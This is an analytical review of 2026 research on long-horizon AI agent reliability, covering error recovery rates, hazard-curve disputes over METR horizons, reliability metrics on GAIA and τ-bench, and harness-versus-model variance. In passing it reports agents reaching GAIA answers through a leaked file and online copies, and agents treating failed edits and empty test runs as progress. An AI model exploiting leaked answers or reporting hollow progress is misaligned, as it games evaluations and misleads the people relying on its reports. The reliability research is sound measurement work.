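Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but never fully removed the error. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. The absence of full recoveries is mostly a result of how the researchers chose what to examine. They included only failed runs and traced an error in each whose effects lasted to the end, so an error that an agent had fully repaired could not appear in the sample. The study can therefore show where unrepaired errors come from, but it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover.

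For each run, Claude also judged which controls could have observed the error and acted on it.

| Control | Runs it could have reached, of 95 |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 70 |
| A task contract, which fixes the goal, limits and acceptance test at the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 |
| A stop rule for stalled runs | 38 |
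| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stop rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. For example, if the maintenance agent has been wrong for an hour about which backup failed, restoring its memory from ten minutes earlier will not help.

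These judgments are untested, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place. They also report no comparison between Claude's annotations and a human's on the same questions. They did compare the errors Claude identified with the steps that human labellers had marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs with such labels.

The model provider's content filter, rather than agent error, caused some of the failures. A text search of one set of 58 runs showed that the filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

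### After the first mistake

Estimating how often agents recover from mistakes requires both successful and failed runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. Of these, 1,122 had an identifiable first mistake. The agent never solved the task in 69.5% of those 1,122 runs, and it never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of them.

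Two people marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and on where it was (0.73). Recovery meant that the agent eventually passed the task's test, so nobody had to judge it. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed its mistake and sorted the mistakes by type. Two such models agreed reasonably well on broad families of mistake (0.66) but poorly on exact categories (0.30).

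The recovery figure leaves out the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single first mistake and went wrong gradually. It may also miss small errors that agents quickly fix, such as a mistyped command corrected on the next line, because a step counts as a mistake only if it takes the agent away from any path that could still solve the task. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery finding directional.

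Recovery also varied greatly between kinds of work. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. Computer use supplied 1,851 of the 2,518 runs, so the overall figure mostly reflects computer use. The software agents were worse at noticing mistakes by themselves, and their own reasoning missed 76% of them. Rahman and colleagues think they recovered because failing tests and error messages revealed the problem and passing tests confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, and nobody checked it by removing the tests from the software tasks.

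To calibrate the three-state model roughly from these rates, suppose the share of runs that recovered equals $r/(r+b)$, the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean before it fails. With $q$ at 0.03 and $b$ at 0.05, the average run would last 139 steps if contaminated runs recovered as often as the software-engineering agents' did, 61 if they recovered as often as the computer-use agents' did, and 53 with no recovery. These estimates are rough because an agent can repair one mistake and fail through another, or solve a task despite a mistake it never repaired. Still, they suggest that setting $r$ to 0.3 is optimistic for work with poor feedback.

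Planning and reasoning errors tended to come first, and faulty actions followed. Planning and reasoning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of the total. The judges classed only about a third of the faulty actions as new errors and attributed the rest to earlier problems. A harness that rejects malformed commands would therefore stop many mistakes without correcting the plan that produces them.

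A separate judge, the control that seemed to address the most failures in the study by Wang and colleagues, may be hard to build. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best identified the exact step in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier. Scout, a small model they trained for this, did better than the large ones. When they used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 82% for a single attempt to 90%. This method works well if a company can run the job in copies and discard the failures, but it does not repair a live system that an agent has already changed.

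### Clusters of errors, and clusters of hard tasks

Mistakes in these runs tended to follow other mistakes. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

Hard tasks alone could make an error at least ten times likelier after a wrong step than after a correct one, even if errors don't cause further errors. Suppose that an agent gets 50% of its steps wrong on the hardest 5% of tasks and 1% wrong on the rest, that all runs are equally long, and that no error affects any other. Across all steps, the chance of an error is 2.3% after a correct step and 36.5% after a wrong one, because most wrong steps come from the hard tasks, where the next step also has a 50% chance of being wrong.

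Some of the clustering seems to remain when the task is held constant. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wilson Lee, which compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual successful path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. This fits the experiment with edited histories, where errors caused more errors.

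### The half-life dispute

Differences in difficulty also complicate a dispute about METR's horizon measurements. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that the data were explained well by a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

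Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes what happened next. Other analysts fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely. The hazard is constant if the shape $\kappa$ is 1 and falls with time if $\kappa$ is below 1. Fergus Hamilton estimated shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord revised the earlier view, concluding that agents' hazard is probably not constant and that it declines as a task goes on.

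With a falling hazard ($\kappa = 0.7$), the 99% horizon is about 1/420 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard. A company that wants very high reliability should therefore not take comfort from a falling hazard. It does help on very long tasks, where success at four times the 50% horizon would be 16% instead of 6%.

But METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, and does not track how the hazard changes during a single task. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent's hazard is a constant 0.01 per minute on half the tasks and a constant 0.1 per minute on the other half. The pooled curve then behaves as follows.

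| Task length in minutes | Success rate over all tasks | Share of successes from the easier kind | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 64% | 71% | 0.036 |
| 30 | 40% | 94% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 28% | 99.5% | 0.010 |

The apparent hazard at 30 minutes is the average of the two hazards, weighted by the runs that survive:

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{-0.3} + 0.1\,e^{-3}}{e^{-0.3} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.016.$$

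The failure rate among runs still in progress falls by more than two thirds in half an hour, although it doesn't fall for any individual task. Runs on the harder tasks fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easier ones.

Zhao proves that this can happen in general. Any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. METR's fitted logistic curve could too, if its slope $\beta$ is at most 1, meaning the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. If $\beta$ is below 1, the same curve could also come from tasks whose hazards all rise, or from tasks whose hazards fall, though no more steeply than the curve suggests. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all imply exactly the same curve.

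For Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, a ratio that is consistent with all three explanations. Zhao's fits to METR's original data put the ratio for o3 and GPT-5 slightly below the threshold, where Zhao's model allows only a rising hazard, so the answer for those two models depends on how the analyst fits the curve.

### What repeated runs add

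Running the same task twice gives more information. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run would survive for twice as long, since $(e^{-\lambda t})^2 = e^{-2\lambda t}$. This holds however much the tasks differ from one another. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a longer run is more dangerous than the first, so two successes on a task of length $t$ are as likely as one success on a task shorter than $2t$. Zhao extends this to any Weibull shape $k$ within a task:

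$$\Pr(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

For $k = 1$ the equivalent length is $2t$, and for $k = 2$ it is about $1.4t$.

If the hazard were constant, requiring four successes in a row instead of one would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4 in METR's data, which suggests that the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao's own analysis of METR's original data pointed the same way for each of the five strongest models, even when it compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault.

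The newer data gave less support for a rising hazard. The same comparison between batches was possible for five strong models and indicated a rise in three. When Zhao compared all runs on tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

The calculation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Real tasks may well violate it. A backup fault that takes a person eight hours to fix may involve longer logs and more servers from the start, so the agent could be more likely to fail even in its first steps. Longer tasks would then have lower success rates than a constant hazard predicts, even if the hazard did not rise during any of them.

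Zhao tested the assumption on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another, with both numbers taken from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B computed chains of 24 or 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. Across 100 chains, each run eight times at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there and in 573 of 800 when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

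Doubling the length of the lists while still asking for only 24 results added just 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, but accounted for most of its loss. The same change accounted for about half of the loss in gpt-oss-20b. Both models therefore made more errors on steps they could do, simply because those steps came in a longer task.

The experiment also gave direct evidence that the chance of completing a chain fell faster than geometrically. If the second half of a 48-step chain were no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. For Qwen3-8B, it was 50 to 63 percentage points below that square on average, depending on the experiment. For gpt-oss-20b, on 96-step chains, it was 13 points below the corresponding square. This comparison uses different points in the same runs, so it does not need the prefix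 assumption. It shows that the risk of failure per step rose as at least some of the chains went on, but it is weak evidence about agents, which use tools and can correct themselves.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task. The cause may have been the shorter lists or the removal of the model's earlier reasoning. It could be useful to do the same with an agent by checking the state halfway through a job and continuing from there with a fresh context, but this works only if someone or something can verify that state.

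### A claim of faster decay

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that agents' reliability declines "super-linearly" as tasks get longer. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, divided into four groups by how long a human would need, from under 5 minutes to over 120 minutes. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

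These averages do not support decay faster than a constant hazard. The longest tasks take a person at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant hazard would lower the score from 0.90 to about $0.90^{24}$, or 0.08, far below the 0.44 that Khanal and colleagues observed. That calculation ignores the partial credit that the scores give for finished subtasks. If an agent earned credit evenly until it failed, a constant hazard would lower the score to about 0.19, still less than half the observed score. The document scores are even further from such a decline.

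Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that human time may be the wrong measure of task length. If the longest software tasks needed fewer than about eight times as many agent steps as the shortest, the fall from 0.90 to 0.44 would be faster than a constant chance of failure at each step predicts. Checking this would require the number of steps and the rate of complete success for each group of tasks.

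They also expect faster decay because a confused agent tends to stay confused, which makes errors cluster. For a given number of errors, though, clustering makes the bad runs worse but leaves more runs with no errors. Suppose agents make 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each. About 37% of runs have no errors if the errors are independent, compared with about 82% if they come in bursts of five.

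Khanal and colleagues also report "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, in up to 19% of runs for the strongest models. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within a few steps. It might flag an agent that is exploring a hard problem and would miss one stuck repeating a single call, so the figure is a poor measure of instability.

### An experiment that could settle it

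Zhao recommends that benchmark designers record at preset checkpoints whether each run is still correct, and run some tasks in a short and a long version that start the same way. To measure recovery, designers would also have to introduce errors at random, as Sinha and colleagues did, but into the work of agents that use tools.

To test the maintenance agent, engineers could build copies of a broken system with six faults, each visible only after the agent has fixed the one before. A shorter version would contain only the first three. They would run the agent many times on both versions, and a program would inspect the system after each repair. In a randomly chosen half of the longer runs, the harness would also make one harmful but reversible change after the third repair, such as pointing the backup at the wrong disk, and record it in the agent's history as the agent's own work. The program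 would then check after every step whether the agent had corrected that change.

Comparing the first three repairs in the two versions would test the prefix assumption. Measuring the failure rate at each later fault separately for each system would show whether the hazard rises or falls, without mixing easy systems with hard ones. Tracking the introduced errors would give the recovery rate and show how it changes over time. If agents repair most errors within a few steps and almost none after that, frequent checks would be worthwhile. If the recovery rate stays steady, an agent with more time would eventually correct most of its errors, unless something irreversible happened first.

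## Does reliability come from the model or from the software around it?

An experiment like that would measure how often one model in one harness recovers. If the rate were low, the company still wouldn't know whether to buy a better model or write better software. Two research groups published evidence on that choice in 2026. One gave 15 models the same harness on each benchmark, and the other ran each of three models in three harnesses.

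### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws four dimensions of reliability from how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaves the same way when it gets the same task again | Agreement of outcomes, actions and costs across runs |
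| Robustness | Keeps working when conditions change | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Knows when it has probably failed | 1 minus the mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Does little harm when it goes wrong | 1 minus the risk, defined below |

To measure outcome consistency, they ran each task five times. If a share $p$ of the runs on a task succeed, the task's score is $(2p - 1)^2$. The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

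A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. Suppose two maintenance agents each repair 60% of backup faults. One always repairs the same six kinds of fault out of ten and always fails on the other four, so it scores 1. The other repairs every kind of fault in three runs out of five, so it scores 0.04. The company can use the first agent safely by sending the four kinds it can't repair to an engineer, but it can't do this with the second, which may fail on any kind of fault.

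An agent that always fails also counts as consistent. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, which no other agent exceeded, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The measure also depends partly on accuracy. At an accuracy of $a$, it cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.36 at 80%.

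Risk is the chance that the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity when it does:

$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose that in 100 tasks one agent puts files in the wrong folder 12 times (low severity) and another deletes three archives (high severity). Both have a risk of 0.03 and a safety score of 0.97, though few companies would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which is the mean of the other three dimensions, because averaging hides rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can hide them too.

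### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The researchers tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on GAIA's 165 validation questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

To test robustness, they had GPT-4o reword each request five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of an injected fault, such as a timeout or server error. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

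Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. In the table, the figures for Google's models come from Princeton University's *Provider* page, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from its *Agent* page.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
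|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The newer Gemini model, which Google released eleven months after the older one, failed half as many GAIA tasks, but its reliability score was only 18% closer to perfect. The two improvements were closer on τ-bench, where the newer model failed 37% fewer tasks and its reliability score was 26% closer to perfect.

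GPT-5.5 was especially inconsistent on GAIA, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Each task with mixed results loses between 0.64 and 0.96 of a point, so over five runs the model must have passed some attempts and failed others on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. Even the most consistent agents, at 0.84, had mixed results on between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks. These figures may overstate the agents' consistency, because the researchers switched off random sampling where the model allowed it. Much of the remaining variation therefore came from sources such as rounding and server load.

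Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

### What did improve

The overall score shows small gains, but one of its components, predictability, shows a large improvement. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, predictability rises from 0.43 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.84 for the highest. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82, and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had almost no room to rise.

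Most of the gain in predictability came from better calibration, which is how closely an agent's reported confidence matches its actual success rate. Agents did not consistently get better at discrimination, which is telling the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If the maintenance agent had Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores, its engineers would know roughly how many of its repairs were bad but not which ones to check.

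Newer models also broke fewer rules. The share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% to 99% on the dashboard, and the newest models are near the top of that range. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Most models seemed to handle tool faults almost perfectly, but much of this was due to automatic retries in the software. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 10%, of the faults reach the agent, so a 20% fault rate becomes about 2%. A few automatic retries can therefore absorb most brief faults, but the test doesn't measure how a model would cope if one call in five returned an error.

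Rewording a request hurt performance more than breaking a tool did. On the GAIA benchmark, rewording cut one agent's accuracy by a third but did not reduce another's.

### How far to trust the scores

Each of the 26 airline tasks used from τ-bench counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is less than one task. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment. Rabanser and colleagues note that a different harness could have produced a different profile.

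The team's corrections show how much the results depend on the scoring formula and the test harness. In the preprint, an error in the consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The team also found that its GAIA harness let agents reach the answers through a file in the working folder and copies of the benchmark online. The same harness lacked software for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. Five failures on such a task would have counted as perfect consistency, even though the harness, not the model, caused them.

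The final results include these fixes and four newer models. All four were clearly more accurate, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no results for models released after May.

### Whether capability makes the measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would automatically be consistent, but they regard this argument for relying on better models as irrelevant in practice. Agents are far from perfect, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until agents always succeed, two with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, like the two that each repair 60% of faults.

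In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate for its reliability to stop mattering. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, so they reject a straight-line projection of the current trend, which they admit would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

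That expectation is also an assumption, but it makes a large difference to the estimate. If the shortfall keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate as between the two Gemini models, cutting it tenfold would take about a decade on GAIA and seven years on τ-bench. Two models are far too few for a forecast, but the calculation shows that slow progress so far is compatible with anything from three years to much longer.

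The reply establishes that reliability is worth measuring separately, but not what would improve it. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so its results don't show how much of the inconsistency a different harness would have removed.

### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar capability, the harness (the software around the model) often affects performance more than the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Because the model keeps no state between calls, any feedback about a mistake has to reach it through the harness. In control theory terms, the harness is the controller and the model is one of the parts it controls.

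They name three properties of the controller that should determine how well an agent holds up over a long run. One is stability, in the sense of not moving further from the goal on average. Another is context drift, the rate at which information relevant to the task disappears from the context. They define it as

$$\delta_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_t$ describe the meaning of the context at the start and at step $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The last is control lag, $\tau = t_c - t_d$, the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem at $t_d$ and a correction reaching the model at $t_c$. If a copy fails at step 10 and the maintenance agent hears of it only at step 14, it may have deleted the originals in between.

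The ideas are useful, but the definitions need work. An agent that has read the logs and found a broken disk should have a different context from the one it started with, so $\delta_t$ penalizes learning as well as forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more practical measure, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints that are still in the context. This share would fall when the context loses the engineer's remark about the March archive, but not merely because the agent read a log.

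Control lag leaves out errors that the harness never detects, such as an agent's false belief about which colleague received a message. It also ends when the correction arrives, even if the model ignores it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually ignored corrections.

How well an agent responds to a problem that has already occurred depends partly on the model, because the harness controls what feedback the model gets but the model still has to use it. In the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues, models that think before answering were hardly affected by errors in their history, while models without thinking got worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that upgrading the model does not improve the response.

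### How much scores vary with the harness

Let $B$ be the benchmark score of model $M$ in harness $H$. Across a set of models and harnesses, its variance has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big]}_{\text{harness}} + \text{interaction}.$$

The model part measures how much models differ after averaging over harnesses, and the harness part does the reverse. The interaction is large when a harness helps some models more than others. For example, a harness that checks every answer should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

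On public leaderboards, the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests agents on real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard harness. On a small version of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. But different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, and the harnesses differ in many ways at once.

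Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They built three harnesses:

- The minimal harness kept the whole history, gave long tool descriptions and did not retry failed calls.
- The improved one shortened the history, retrieved relevant earlier steps, offered fewer tools and retried failures.
- The full one added a check at every step, detection of repeated actions, validation of the output and rollback to an earlier state.

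Each combination of model and harness attempted all the tasks twice, with up to 50 steps per task. The scores are the average percentage solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. Both variances include the interaction between harness and model. Applying the formula to the table gives 88% of the variance to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model.

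Based on the logs, this may be because agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke something else. The improved harness limited agents to a narrower range of actions. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had tested nothing, both of which agents had been treating as progress. It cost about 10% more to run than the minimal one.

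Other data also suggest that checking helps. Kirgis (2025) reported an analysis of 2,184 agent runs at Princeton in which agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. This is a correlation, and tasks with answers that are easy to check may also be easier in other ways.

### Similar models and a weak baseline

The thesis covers only models of similar capability. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, so the model's share of the variance was bound to be small. That share can be very large when the models differ more in capability. In the Princeton study, the accuracy of models running in the same harness ranged from 12.9% to 79.2% on GAIA.

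Both the model and the harness have large effects on scores in another Princeton benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Princeton University's *Claude Code* page lists scores from 42% to 78% for four Claude models in that harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42% in Princeton's specialized harness and 33% in its general one, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page. Scores thus varied by 36 points across the models in Claude Code and by 44 points across the harnesses used with Opus 4.5. Some of the difference between harnesses may come from grading, because Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard notes that the Claude Code result looked especially good after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand.

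The size of the harness effect depends just as much on which harnesses the researchers include. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to differ in the properties that matter in the theory, and the minimal one is a deliberately weak baseline that few companies would use. Without it, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. The harness still matters more than the model, but for Kimi K2.6, moving from the improved harness to the full one added only 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their ratio holds elsewhere.

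In the reported experiment, changing the harness also reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts, so the experiment is stronger evidence that harnesses affect scores than that they change which model scores higher.

The two runs of each combination were surprisingly close, never differing by more than one point. If just ten of the 100 tasks had been coin flips, the chance of such close agreement in all nine combinations would have been about 1 in 500. These agents may have been much more consistent than those in the Princeton study, or successes and failures on different tasks may have happened to cancel out. More runs, with results for each task, would help show which explanation is right.

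Also, the thesis is about long tasks, but a person would need less than an hour for 91 of the 100 tasks used.

### A better score is not the same as reliability

All of these experiments compare average success rates. A harness can raise the average without making the agent more reliable in the ways that Rabanser and colleagues measure. For example, if a new harness makes the maintenance agent retry every failed command, the agent may complete more repairs, but without idempotency keys it may also enlarge the same disk twice. A gate that stops dangerous deletions would reduce harm but might lower the average success rate.

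The results therefore support the software view less directly than the factor of 7.8 suggests. They show that engineers can get much better performance from a given model by changing the software around it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure harm. They also did not estimate drift, lag or recovery in their experiment, so it does not show that the harness works through the mechanisms in their theory.

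Reliability also depends on the task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's small set of structured tools makes consistent behavior easier. But each benchmark had its own harness, so the software may account for some of the difference.

### An experiment that could separate them

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers either test every model in the same harness, or vary models and harnesses together and report all three parts of the variance. Google (2026) took the first approach when it reported Terminal-Bench 2.1 results for the default harness only. This ranks models fairly in that harness, but the ranking may not hold in another.

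The second approach could answer the question about reliability if it used the Princeton measures as outcomes. For the maintenance agent, engineers might test four models, two close rivals and two a year older. They would switch four harness components on and off independently: retries, history shortening, checks after each action, and rollback. That makes 16 harnesses and 64 combinations of model and harness. With 30 broken systems and five runs of each, the experiment would need 9,600 runs. Testing a well-chosen half of the harnesses would still show the main effects.

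Every combination of model and harness would face the same injected faults, which would reach the model unless the harness's retries caught them. The engineers would record success, consistency, the severity of any damage and the number of steps before the agent recovered. They would then split the variance separately for each measure. Rollback might greatly reduce the damage but hardly change the success rate, while a newer model might raise the success rate but hardly reduce the damage. Whether reliability comes from the model or the harness would then depend on the kind of reliability being measured.

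The engineers could study the effect of the environment by giving half of the systems clear error messages and the other half vague ones. This would test Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that good feedback helps agents recover. They would also have to include harnesses that companies actually use in order to draw conclusions about harnesses in general. In a set built for an experiment, the share of variance due to the harness depends on how bad the designers made the worst one.

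## Do plans, more tools and more agents help or hurt?

The harness experiments changed many features at once, so they give little guidance on any single feature. Engineers often have to decide whether an agent should write a plan before it acts, have more tools, or have helper agents. Each addition raises success on some tasks and lowers it on others.

### Committing to a plan

A step-by-step agent such as ReAct chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far. A plan-first agent writes a sequence of steps and then carries them out. The agent can return to the plan after a distraction, and a person or a program can check the plan before the agent changes anything.

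Checking matters most when a task has many requirements. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of agent failures, describes TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of trips that must satisfy many constraints at once. GPT-4 met individual constraints far more often than all of them together, and only 0.6% of its plans were fully valid. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding programs that check plans against formal rules raised the rate much further. The agents lost sight of the whole task while working on one part, failed to look things up when they needed to, and lost track of which constraints they had already met.

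A wrong plan can do more harm than a wrong step. Suppose a faulty program is filling the backup disk and would fill any disk, but the maintenance agent decides that the disk is too small and plans a move to a larger one. The plan stays in the context, so every later step starts from the wrong diagnosis, and each archive copied looks like progress. By the time the new disk fills up, the agent has moved archives and changed settings, and a correct repair has to deal with those changes too.

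Replanning can fix this, but it also lets the agent abandon a good plan. Suppose the first diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an agent that keeps to it succeeds exactly when it is right. If the agent can change its plan once, notices 80% of its wrong diagnoses, and gets the second diagnosis right 60% of the time, replanning adds $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.6$, or 14.4 percentage points, to its success rate. If it also abandons a share $f$ of its correct diagnoses and fails in those runs, it loses $0.7f$. An agent that abandons 10% of its correct diagnoses succeeds in 77% of runs, while one that abandons 30% succeeds in 63%, which is worse than the 70% it would get without replanning. Replanning helps only if $f$ is below about 21%. With no limit on changes, the agent could also go back and forth between two plans, like the switching controllers of Eslami and Yu.

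*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri et al., 2025) found that agents that planned before every action cost more to run and did worse on long tasks, but never planning also limited performance.

Changing plans takes more actions when the agent has to relearn how its environment works. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes the clues about what an agent's tools do, so the agent has to find out by trying them. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 25 actions with the clues and 81 without them. When some of what it had learned stopped being true, it needed 152. This measures relearning rather than replanning, but a maintenance agent would also need extra actions if it found that what it knew about the servers was out of date.

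### What a longer tool list costs

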